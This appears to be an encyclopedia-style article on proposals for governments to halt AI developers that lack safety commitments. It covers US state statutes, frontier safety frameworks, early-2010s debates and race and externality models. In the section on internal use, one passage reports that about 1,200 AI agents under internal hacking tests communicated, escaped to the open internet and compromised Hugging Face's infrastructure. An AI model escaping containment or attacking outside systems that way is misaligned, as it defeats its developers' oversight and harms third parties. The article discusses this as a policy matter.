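# Whether governments should halt AI research groups that lack safety commitments

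## What it would mean to halt an AI research group

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop AI research, training, internal use or release. A long-standing proposal in AI policy would have governments issue such orders against organisations that work on advanced AI and have made no credible commitment to safety. Writers in the early 2010s discussed applying it to groups that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. In 2026 the organisations in question are mostly large companies with products on the market. Supporters argue that a group which takes no precautions endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Opponents doubt that officials could identify such a group fairly, and suspect that others would take over its work.

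An order to halt an AI research group would stop different work depending on what the group is doing at the time, so it helps to know how a company builds an advanced model.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Legislators in the United States have defined the term more precisely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (measured in FLOP, for floating-point operations). Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later refinements. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform that many, and 30,000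 such chips would need a little over three months. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures and exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

These thresholds measure the size of a training effort and of a business. A careful developer crosses them just as a careless one does.

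### From research to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six overlapping stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a usable product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. Research comes before all of these stages and continues alongside them. Researchers propose a new design or training method and try it on small models, often with modest computing power, and the result is an idea. An order to stop research is therefore in part an order to stop people thinking and talking about something, and an inspector would have little to look at.

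Training is far more visible. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) whenever it makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. A government can specify where and when training must stop, and no customer loses a service. But developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it, so a government that halts training before the model exists has to rely on a forecast of its abilities. Halting only pre-training would also not stop a group's models from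 improving. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use.

Once a model works, the developer's own staff can use it, sometimes well before anybody else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the uses that matter most, among them AI research itself, the generation of training data, the evaluation of other models and the upkeep of the company's infrastructure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use upstream of release, on the ground that a company which speeds up its research with its best model is already shaping the next one, out of public view. Legal vocabulary makes this stage easy to miss. Both the California and the New York statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, whereas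 Bengio and colleagues count internal use as a form of deployment. An order against deployment in the statutory sense would leave a group free to run its model on its own research around the clock. (Both legislatures deal with internal use separately: large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of its catastrophic risks, by default every three months.)

Harm can reach outsiders from this stage too. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally in July 2026, with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government with power only over releases could not have forbidden the tests, because they did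 not involve a release.

Whether a model's release can be undone depends on how the developer released it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers and sells access can withdraw it quickly. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, or weights, and an order that binds the developer doesn't remove the copies people already have. An order that only prohibits release also leaves the developer with the weights, so staff can keep using them and thieves may try to steal them.

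### Safety commitments

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test for serious dangers and act on what it finds. These commitments are usually conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes them as commitments to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the developer needs time to prepare those protections.

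If a model can coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, its developer must offer it only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get that help. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy such a model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on this rule, since those who expect it never to arrive are committing to little more than some testing.

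Developers set out their safety commitments in a frontier safety framework, which usually pairs capability thresholds with required responses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI commits to halting further development at its "critical" level until its safeguards reach the matching standard, and Meta commits to withholding release at "high" risk and stopping development at "critical". Amazon commits only to keeping a dangerous model from public deployment until mitigations are ready. At the top tier of the chipmaker Nvidia's framework, an independent committee, such as the company's own ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment. A group can therefore publish a framework without promising to stop any work. There are few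 outside checks on whether companies keep their promises, and the one study that Bengio and colleagues cite on this point found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

A commitment can also be a legal duty. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes California's statute as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The statute requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The New York State Legislature imposes the same duty, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both statutes list the subjects that a framework must cover, and neither list includes a promise to stop work.

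### The range of interventions

Governments can act on an AI developer in many ways short of shutting it down. The list below runs roughly from the mildest to the strongest.

1. A disclosure duty obliges the developer to publish or report certain facts and lets the work continue. New York's version has a harder edge: a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. But the filing covers identity, ownership and contacts, with nothing on safety, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* gives the penalty for lacking one as $1,000 a day.
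2. A funding cut takes away public grants, contracts or computing time. It can end a university project. A company with private investors will hardly notice.
3. A licence reverses the starting point, since the developer must obtain permission before it begins. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill in the US Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act, under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" work. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the Trump administration already runs a de facto licensing system through its unpublished framework for new models, although the executive order behind it disclaims any such requirement.
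4. A delayed release keeps a finished model from the public for a time. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports a draft that would turn such requests into a power.
5. A recall removes a model already on the market. The European Commission can require this of the provider of a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act, and a US export-control order had a similar effect on two Anthropic models in June 2026.
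6. A ban on a training run forbids the developer to make a particular model, or orders it to stop partway.
7. Closure of a group ends its AI work at every stage, research and internal use included. Someone then has to decide what becomes of the weights, the chips and the staff.
8. A general ban forbids a kind of AI to everyone. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on legislation that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, usually understood as AI far beyond human ability in most fields.

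The order is approximate. Refusing a group a licence amounts to banning it from training, but a licensing scheme that approves every applicant is less restrictive than a one-month delay. Duration also matters, since a two-week closure may harm a group less than an indefinite recall.

Halting groups that lack safety commitments is among the stronger measures, along with training bans and closures. It differs from most measures under discussion in 2026 more in its trigger, the fact or finding that entitles a government to issue the order, than in its severity. Under the House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a draft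 that Anthropic has circulated would allow a block only on an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Both bills respond to a danger, whereas a missing commitment is a fact about the organisation. A group can lack a safety framework and have a harmless model, or have an admirable framework and a dangerous model. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds current kill-switch proposals dangerously unclear about who would act, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. A trigger based on commitments would need to settle the same questions.

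### Stopping everyone and stopping the careless

Debates about halting AI often confuse two questions: whether to stop everyone, and whether to stop only those who take no precautions. An aviation regulator faces the same choice between closing the airspace and grounding an airline that has no maintenance programme. The Ban Superintelligence Act combines the two approaches, as it would outlaw one kind of AI for all developers and issue permits to some of them for work on less capable AI.

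The arguments for a general halt and a selective halt rest on different premises, which partly conflict. The usual argument for a general halt is that nobody yet knows how to build very advanced AI safely, so even conscientious groups run an unacceptable risk. A selective halt makes sense only if precautions do some good and some groups take them. Anyone who thinks existing safety frameworks are worthless therefore has little reason to single out the groups that lack one, and might oppose a selective halt because it would seem to endorse the others. Someone who thinks the frameworks work well and wants AI to advance quickly could consistently support a selective halt and reject a general one.

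General and selective halts also require different judgments from a government. For a general halt, officials must define the forbidden technology and judge its danger, but they need not compare one company with another. For a selective halt, they must judge a particular organisation, which leaves room for error and favouritism. But the halted group can resume work by adopting a safety commitment, though it may adopt one on paper only. A selective halt also encourages displacement, the movement of work, staff or advantage from the halted group to others that carry on. Displacement to more careful groups is part of the purpose, but if the other groups are less careful, or abroad and out of reach, the halt may leave the world no safer. A general halt avoids displacement within a country but not across borders.

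As of December 2026, none of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in October gives a government the power to close a group solely because it has no safety commitment. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement of any kind. South Korea comes closest. After an investigation, its science minister may order an AI operator to stop breaching its safety duties, which may require the operator to stop providing the system. The survey leaves out general enforcement powers, so a government might still reach a similar result under another law.

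## How the question was argued in the early 2010s

Proposals to let governments halt AI research groups that lack safety commitments are older than most of the companies they would now apply to. Few people took part in the early debate: some computer scientists, a law professor, a sociologist, and the regulars of a handful of mailing lists and forums. Nobody had built anything much like AGI, so they argued about hypothetical projects. Most of their exchanges took place from 2010 to 2013, but one in 2003 set the terms of the debate.

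### One enforceable rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the small American non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had introduced the term Friendly AI for advanced AI that acts to benefit humans. The institute's guidelines for building it gave governments almost no role. The institute expected any rules Congress adopted to be unworkable. It also thought rules were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well.

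In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that it was a fundamental error to expect researchers to choose what the largest AIs valued, because their employers would make that choice. Companies would build machines that pursued profit, and governments would build machines that pursued political and military power. A researcher would publish a breakthrough, sell it or produce it for an employer, or a government would seize it, as happened to work on cryptography in the 1970s. Hibbard expected the most powerful AI to run on five-billion-dollar computers, too expensive for any individual. He argued that only a public movement, acting through elected government and an agency that monitored AI projects, could force the owners of such machines to protect everybody's interests.

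On 26 May Yudkowsky replied by challenging advocates of regulation to name one rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe "singularity" more likely if the government tried to enforce it. (The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves.) He said no advocate had yet met this challenge. Many people had called for regulation, but he had never heard anyone propose a specific one.

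Three days later Hibbard attempted a draft in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). It would require any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. A machine counts as learning if its responses to inputs change over time. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15, high enough to exclude weather forecasting but low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. Owners of large but harmless learning systems could apply for exemptions and accept inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

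Hibbard described a strict and a looser way of enforcing the rule. In the strict version, only the government could develop learning machines above the threshold. It would run something like the Manhattan Project, with competing designs and enough money to lure talented people away from illegal work. The looser version would also license outside projects. Inspectors would sit in the licensed design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied. Hibbard proposed two ways to catch illegal projects. The first was informers, because ambitious projects need many people and people fall out. The second was chips that stopped working in large clusters unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

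Hibbard met about half of the challenge. His threshold is a number that an inspector can check, and two decades later legislators in California and New York also used a number to define frontier developers. But his number, N, has become outdated. Three chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second exceed it, while a machine running at N would need more than 3,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations that the two state laws use as their threshold.

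The requirement that Hibbard's rule placed on developers was a worse problem. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox give the example of a disastrous machine that maximises happiness by turning people into passive recipients of an electrical feed to the brain's pleasure centres. A government that enforced the rule perfectly might have obliged every developer to build such a machine. Officials who halt a group for having no safety commitment run less risk of this because they need not specify a safe design, though they do have to judge whether a commitment is worth anything.

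Hibbard argued for regulation because he thought it would be dangerous to do without it, but he did not claim to have solved the problem. He listed events that could wreck his plan, including Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan.

### A 75% risk and a ten-year ban

In July 2010 James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asked on one of the institute's mailing lists why the people who feared AI most were not fighting, by political and even military means, to stop the research. He described a subculture in which half the members expected AI to solve all of mankind's problems and the other half were about 75% certain that it would annihilate mankind. He said the pessimists invited the optimists to their conferences, gave them standing ovations, and discussed how a friendly,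 godlike AI might save everyone.

Hughes wanted state agencies to regulate AGI by the same mechanisms as earlier technologies, and he was not asking anyone to join such a fight. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field that first appeared in 2013, reports his view that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. His question was still fair, and it drew several answers in online discussion.

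One respondent, who put the risk of death by AI at 75% or more, saw no contradiction in the behaviour that puzzled Hughes, presumably because the same technology could turn out either way. This respondent supported research on Friendly AI and thought that trying to prevent AI indefinitely was bound to fail and "utter folly". Somebody else asked whether it was a greater folly than allowing something with a 75% chance of destroying the human race.

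Whether a ban is justified depends on how it would change the risk to humanity. Suppose humanity has a 25% chance of surviving if research goes ahead now, and a ban would delay AGI by ten years. Let q be the chance that something else destroys humanity in those ten years, and r the chance that AGI does so when it arrives. Humanity then survives with probability (1 − q)(1 − r), and on this measure the ban is worth having if the result exceeds 0.25. If q is 2%, r only has to fall from 75% to a little under 74.5%, which almost any sensible use of the ten years would achieve. But if the ban drives the work to people who care less about safety, and r rises to 95%, the chance of survival drops to about 5%.

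The participants disagreed about each term of this problem, though none of them wrote it down in this form. One expected a ban to delay AI by a few years at most and to turn a 75% risk into a near certainty. This participant thought delay might help only if it lasted until scientists could copy human minds into computers, because such "uploads" would keep roughly human morals and could work on the safety problem themselves. Another thought a ten-year delay was realistic, because AI research is hard and a serious global ban would disrupt its funding, recruitment and collaboration. This participant also argued that established researchers had worked in the open and would be easy to watch, so any secret effort would depend on novices. A further concern was q, since a longer wait gives humanity more time to go extinct in some other way.

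The participant who defended the ten-year figure also gave the best reason to doubt that it mattered, arguing that governments would be willing to impose a ban only once AGI was so close that a ban would do more harm than good.

Most of the debate concerned a ban on all AI research groups. One contributor came close to proposing a selective halt, suggesting that people should suppress other research that was dangerously close to success if this gave a Friendly AI project more time. Such a halt lowers r as long as the protected project is safer than the others, but the project's own supporters would be the ones vouching for it. In 2011, a forum contributor suggested the milder approach of lobbying governments to defund dangerous projects. This would have required no new power to forbid anything, and it might have worked when universities did much of the research.

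### State funding instead of prohibition

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted governments to use money in the opposite way. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) rejects both prohibition and heavy regulation, mainly because nobody could verify that others were complying. Inspecting nuclear weapons programs is already difficult, even though they depend on relatively few technologies and need substantial infrastructure. Many routes might lead to AGI, some still undiscovered, and a researcher could follow one in a garage or with only the resources of a college. A treaty would therefore restrain only the countries that intended to comply. Since armies depend so heavily on computing power, those countries would give an advantage to what McGinnis calls "the worst nations on earth".

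McGinnis doubted that a prohibition would work even within one country, because people could make so much money by breaking it. Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had proposed that scientists take a kind of Hippocratic oath not to work on AI that could displace the human race. McGinnis expected many to refuse the oath and others to disregard it. Even scientists who meant to keep it would have difficulty, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI.

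McGinnis was also less afraid than Joy. People assume that intelligent machines will want power because human beings do, but humans owe that trait to evolution, and machines will not have the same history. He thought indifference to human welfare a likelier fault than malevolence, and one that programmers could cure much more easily. (He did concede that a will to power might emerge from some lines of research.)

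McGinnis proposed that the United States pay for Friendly AI. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists, modelled on those of the National Institutes of Health, would choose projects that both advanced AI and had appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and expand if it worked. If its machines kept a lead in computing power, they could help find defences against more dangerous ones. He preferred grants to prizes because the government did not know clearly enough what Friendly AI would look like to set the conditions for winning.

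That admission is a problem for both sides. If officials cannot recognise a safe project, they cannot fairly halt the unsafe ones. But grant panels would also have to judge safeguards, and McGinnis trusted them to do it. The main difference from regulation is that an applicant rejected by a panel loses the grant but may continue with other funding. This is an advantage if the panel is wrong, but if the project is dangerous and continues, the public still faces the danger, even though public money did not fund it.

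### The "AGI Sputnik"

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argue that governments are very unlikely to ban AGI at any time. Both worked on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and would have been among the first people a regulator contacted. They divide the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a technical achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is coming in the short to medium term. The name refers to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 startled the United States into a space race.

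Goertzel and Pitt reason that after a "Sputnik moment" for AGI, some countries might want a ban, but others would see the benefits and press on. Diplomats need years to negotiate a treaty, even against obvious threats such as nuclear weapons and pollution, and a technology in the middle of a breakthrough moves faster than that. During the talks, the countries that had carried on would pull further ahead. Violations would also be hard to detect, because AGI development has no physical effects like those of a nuclear test. The one exception Goertzel and Pitt allow is if progress stalled on severe technical bottlenecks after the Sputnik moment, which might give governments time to build something like the nuclear treaties.

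Goertzel and Pitt also see no chance of a ban before that moment. AI would already be earning money, and any country that slowed its own work would encourage the rest to speed up. A government would also have to define what it was banning. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or searching the web, while AGI does most kinds, but they could find no test that separates advanced narrow AI from early steps towards AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion. Some of OpenCog's own modules worked equally well as narrow AI. Goertzel and Pitt ask how clever a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to become before the state forbade it, and who would stop a hedge fund programmer from swapping the government-approved statistics for a better learning algorithm.

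Goertzel and Pitt's most important claim is that an unsuccessful ban could be far riskier than no ban. Countries that respected it would stop developing AGI and leave the work to "rogue nations". The ban would gain a little time but make it less likely that the first AGI came from people who cared about ethics. They preferred to build AGI early, alongside a theory of its ethics, before computing became so plentiful that careless groups could build it by brute force.

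The argument about definitions is strong against banning a type of technology but weaker against other triggers for a halt. A legislature can count the operations in a training run, or ask whether a company tests its models for serious dangers, without settling what general intelligence is. The history is also more mixed than Goertzel and Pitt suggest. They struggled to find an advanced economy that had slowed a vaguely defined, widely useful technology because of speculative risks, and offered nuclear power as a partial exception. A forum reader suggested government restrictions on cryptography as the nearest case within information technology.

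The claim about failed bans assumes that people who comply are more careful than people who don't, so a ban that only some obey removes the wrong ones. That is plausible for a general ban, especially an international one. A selective halt applies only to the careless group, so it does not itself take careful developers out of the field, though displacement can still do harm.

### Review boards, a treaty and chip factories

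Other writers of the period thought a state could intervene and tried to say how. Yampolskiy and Fox began from research ethics. The law already restricts experiments on people and animals, and institutional review boards have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s. They admitted that these boards have limited formal power and attract criticism, but judged that the boards have managed to regulate experimenters. They wanted similar boards for AI, in which experts trained in the ethical questions that advanced AI raises would read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow work could proceed, and for the rest they proposed measures "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban", along with encouragement for safety research.

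Supporters of restricting AI research gave two reasons. First, a machine that can solve any kind of problem and improve itself could outcompete humans for the resources they need to live, as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Second, an artificial general intelligence modelled on the human mind might feel pain, in which case some experiments on it would be as wrong as the same experiments on a person.

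Of the proposals from these years, Yampolskiy and Fox's comes closest to halting groups that lack safety commitments. They judge researchers by their conduct, calling AGI research unethical when nobody has done careful safety design in advance. But the boards they describe would sort research proposals by subject, so they would have to distinguish narrow AI from AGI, which Goertzel and Pitt's experts had failed to do. It would have been easier for the boards to ask to see the safety design.

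Forum readers raised other objections. The boards would have a lot of power, and somebody would have to make sure their members deserved it. Regulation takes up researchers' time and money, so less scrupulous groups might get to AGI first. "Some random country" might throw out the rules just when they began to matter. One correspondent asked Yampolskiy whether anyone needed the boards yet, given how hard it was to imagine AGI within the next five years.

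Richard Posner, an American federal judge, had a similar idea that was not limited to AI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he suggested a law under which a federal catastrophic risks assessment board would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Judging how dangerous each project is would be better than asking whether it counts as AGI, but it's harder to do, particularly for research that has only just begun. Posner himself thought that dedicated efforts against AGI risk could wait while people gathered more information.

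Both kinds of board would have authority only within their own country. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a treaty proposed by Wilson as possibly the most detailed plan for AGI regulation up to that time. A panel of experts would judge whether AGI, or another dangerous line of research, gave grounds for a "reasonable level of concern". If they agreed that it did, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. Wilson also proposed ethical oversight organisations for researchers, monitoring for abuses of dangerous technologies, and some oversight of scientific publications. Because the experts would judge a whole field, a prohibition would apply to careful and careless laboratories alike. AI researchers disagreed so widely about when AGI would arrive, and whether it was dangerous at all, that a panel needing their agreement might have taken a long time to act.

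In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that governments could delay the emulation of human brains on computers by regulating chip factories, which are easier to find than a researcher with an idea. Branwen reasoned that brain emulation would take enormous computing power, and that to get it, engineers must keep up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every eighteen months to two years. That in turn requires mass production in ever more advanced factories, which are expensive, few in number and vulnerable to governments, though not to terrorists. Branwen extended the argument to AI software, whose creation also depends on the progress of hardware.

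Under the proposal, inspectors would monitor chip factories instead of laboratories, because nobody could build a factory in secret and inspectors would not need to understand code. Critics replied that the major manufacturers would never agree to stop improving their chips, and that China would go ahead with its own factories even if they did. They also called nuclear non-proliferation a very bad analogy. A defender thought the analogy was excellent, because people had once expected practically every country to acquire nuclear weapons within decades, and this did not happen even though a bomb is easier to make than an advanced chip.

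Whichever side was right, regulating the factories would slow everyone who buys chips, including hospitals that use the same processors as reckless AI laboratories. Anthony Berglas had gone further and proposed that states reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones, but he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed such restrictions could work. For a selective halt, the useful part of Branwen's argument is that serious AI work passes through a few large, visible places.

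### "National security"

Most of these writers asked what powers a government would need. Chris Hallquist, a blogger, suspected that the American government needed none. In *AI Policy?*, a November 2013 post that he described as hastily sketched, he guessed that if the government became convinced that a private AI project was dangerous, it would cite "national security" and find some way to shut it down, and that this would basically work.

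Hallquist gave reasons to think that officials would know about such a project. Larger organisations had a better chance than small ones of building human-level AI, but they were also more likely to leak. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency had just shown how badly people follow procedures for keeping secrets, inside government and outside it. The United States could try to sabotage a foreign project, as the Stuxnet computer worm had sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, though perhaps not if the country had nuclear weapons. Hallquist also thought a company might escape the order by lobbying against it or by moving its AI work to Europe or South Korea.

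Some readers thought that he overrated the state, since the United States could not even shut down the Chinese army groups that were attacking American computers. Another reader pointed out that a Commodore 64 with a disk drive and a box of disks had once cost about $2,200 in 2013 dollars, whereas a child could now learn programming on a $35 Raspberry Pi and a $5 memory card. With equipment that cheap, the reader argued, governments could not stop people from doing AI research in secret. The reply was that some software takes a large team to write, and that a secret becomes harder to keep with every person who knows it. McGinnis and Hibbard had disagreed for the same reason. McGinnis pictured a clever person in a garage, while Hibbard and Hallquist pictured a large organisation, and each drew a reasonable conclusion from that picture about whether a government could intervene.

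Hallquist's guess also raises a problem that he did not pursue. A government that can stop a project by invoking national security needs no published test and may not have to show its evidence. This would let it halt a careless group quickly, but it could also halt a careful group that had annoyed it on the same grounds.

### The verdict of the survey

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed most of these proposals and assessed each type. They separated regulation from "relinquishment", meaning the abandonment of any technology that could lead to AGI, and criticized relinquishment much more heavily. They found no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had permanently given up. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had cited China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's renunciation of firearms in the 1600s, but Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that China now has a navy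 and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries did abandon the insecticide DDT and chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but those had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment is not viable. Ray Kurzweil's narrower version, which would forbid some dangerous aspects of a technology and let general work on it continue, drew less criticism from the writers they reviewed.

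In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey*, Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously favoured regulation, despite listing many difficulties. Rules would have to cover the whole world, since a single uncooperative nation might cause a catastrophe. The first country to build AGI could gain so much that restraint in one place might encourage haste in another. Industries with an interest in AGI would lobby over the details. Researchers would have to be persuaded as well as governments, because developers who regarded the rules as an annoyance would follow only the letter of them. Effective policing might require mass surveillance, which few people would accept for the sake of AGI alone. On the other hand, they doubted that anyone could develop AGI as quietly as McGinnis supposed, because advanced research tends to need large investments that others can notice.

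Despite all this, Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation because of the threat of a race. The economist James Miller had argued that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, since a developer who holds back expects somebody else to take the risk first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a similar idea mathematically. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, and they pointed out that governments had brought many other technologies under international rules. They therefore placed regulation among the most promising medium-term responses, but admitted that they did not know which kind would work best.

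They write that avoiding a catastrophe requires nearly all AGIs, not just some, to be either safe or unable to do considerable harm. A selective halt that stops nine careless groups out of ten may therefore achieve much less than nine tenths of its purpose. One developer's safety commitment also offers little protection against another developer that has made none, which is an argument for having the power to stop the second developer.

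By December 2026, events had tested several of the period's predictions.

| Prediction | How it had fared by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| McGinnis, 2010: people can do AI research in a garage, so a state could hardly enforce a ban even on its own residents. | Wrong about the leading systems, which only large and wealthy organisations can afford to train. Small groups can still work on ideas and modify open-weight models. |
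| Goertzel and Pitt, 2012: governments are very unlikely to ban AGI explicitly. | Correct so far in the United States, where bills to outlaw superintelligence exist but are not law. |
| Goertzel and Pitt, 2012: nobody can separate narrow AI from early AGI clearly enough for government policy. | Legislators went around the problem. California and New York define frontier developers by training compute and leave AGI undefined. |
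| Hallquist, *AI Policy?*, 2013: a government that thought a project dangerous would cite national security, and this would basically work. | Partly borne out. A US export-control order in June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market, but it did not close the company. |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015: AGI regulation is unlikely soon, and rules for AI applications will probably not extend to basic research. | Largely correct. The first American frontier AI statute came in 2025, and its duties fall on developers of very large models, with no permit required for basic research. |

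## The case for stopping groups that take no precautions

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation mainly because they feared a race between developers. But a developer with no rivals might also take too few precautions, since most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. And even if every developer meant well, the one that went ahead would probably be the one that had underestimated the danger. A small calculation for each problem helps show what a halt order could do about it.

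### Losses that fall on other people

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes AI risk as an economic externality, a harm that falls on everyone, not just on those who profit from causing it. He compares it to the climate damage from fossil fuels and the side effects of the drug thalidomide, both of which companies found it profitable to ignore.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build a new model. If all goes well, the firm earns $10 billion and its customers gain another $30 billion. If the firm takes no precautions, there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of annual world output. The firm would lose everything it owns, say $100 billion, but no more. Precautions would cost the firm $2 billion and cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative.

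Without precautions, the firm's expected gain in billions of dollars is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. For the world as a whole, the firm included, it is 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −60.4. The same sums for the other choices give:

| The firm's choice | Expected gain to the firm | Expected gain to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Build without precautions | $8.9 billion | −$60.4 billion |
| Build with precautions | $7.9 billion | $28.0 billion |
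| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

The firm's most profitable choice is the only one that leaves the world worse off. If a government forbids only that choice, the firm will pay for the precautions, because it would then earn $7.9 billion instead of nothing. The government may never have to stop any work. On these numbers, banning the whole project would be a mistake because it would lose $28 billion.

The firm would rather build without precautions than not build, unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 9%. For the world, the expected harm of building without precautions outweighs the expected benefit once that chance exceeds 0.4%. Courts often close gaps like this by making companies pay for the harm they do, but no court can collect $10 trillion from a firm worth $100 billion. The firm may also misjudge the odds. Bengio observes that when future risks are uncertain, developers can easily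 convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how competing teams affect one another and does not consider outsiders. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

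A team scores 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The quantity μ reflects how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners, but if it is close to zero, the teams end up taking no precautions at all.

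Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it also loses ε/n, because it runs an extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. Otherwise, the risk grows with the number of teams and with their enmity.

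Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1, meaning the largest possible lead in capability helps a team as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
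| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
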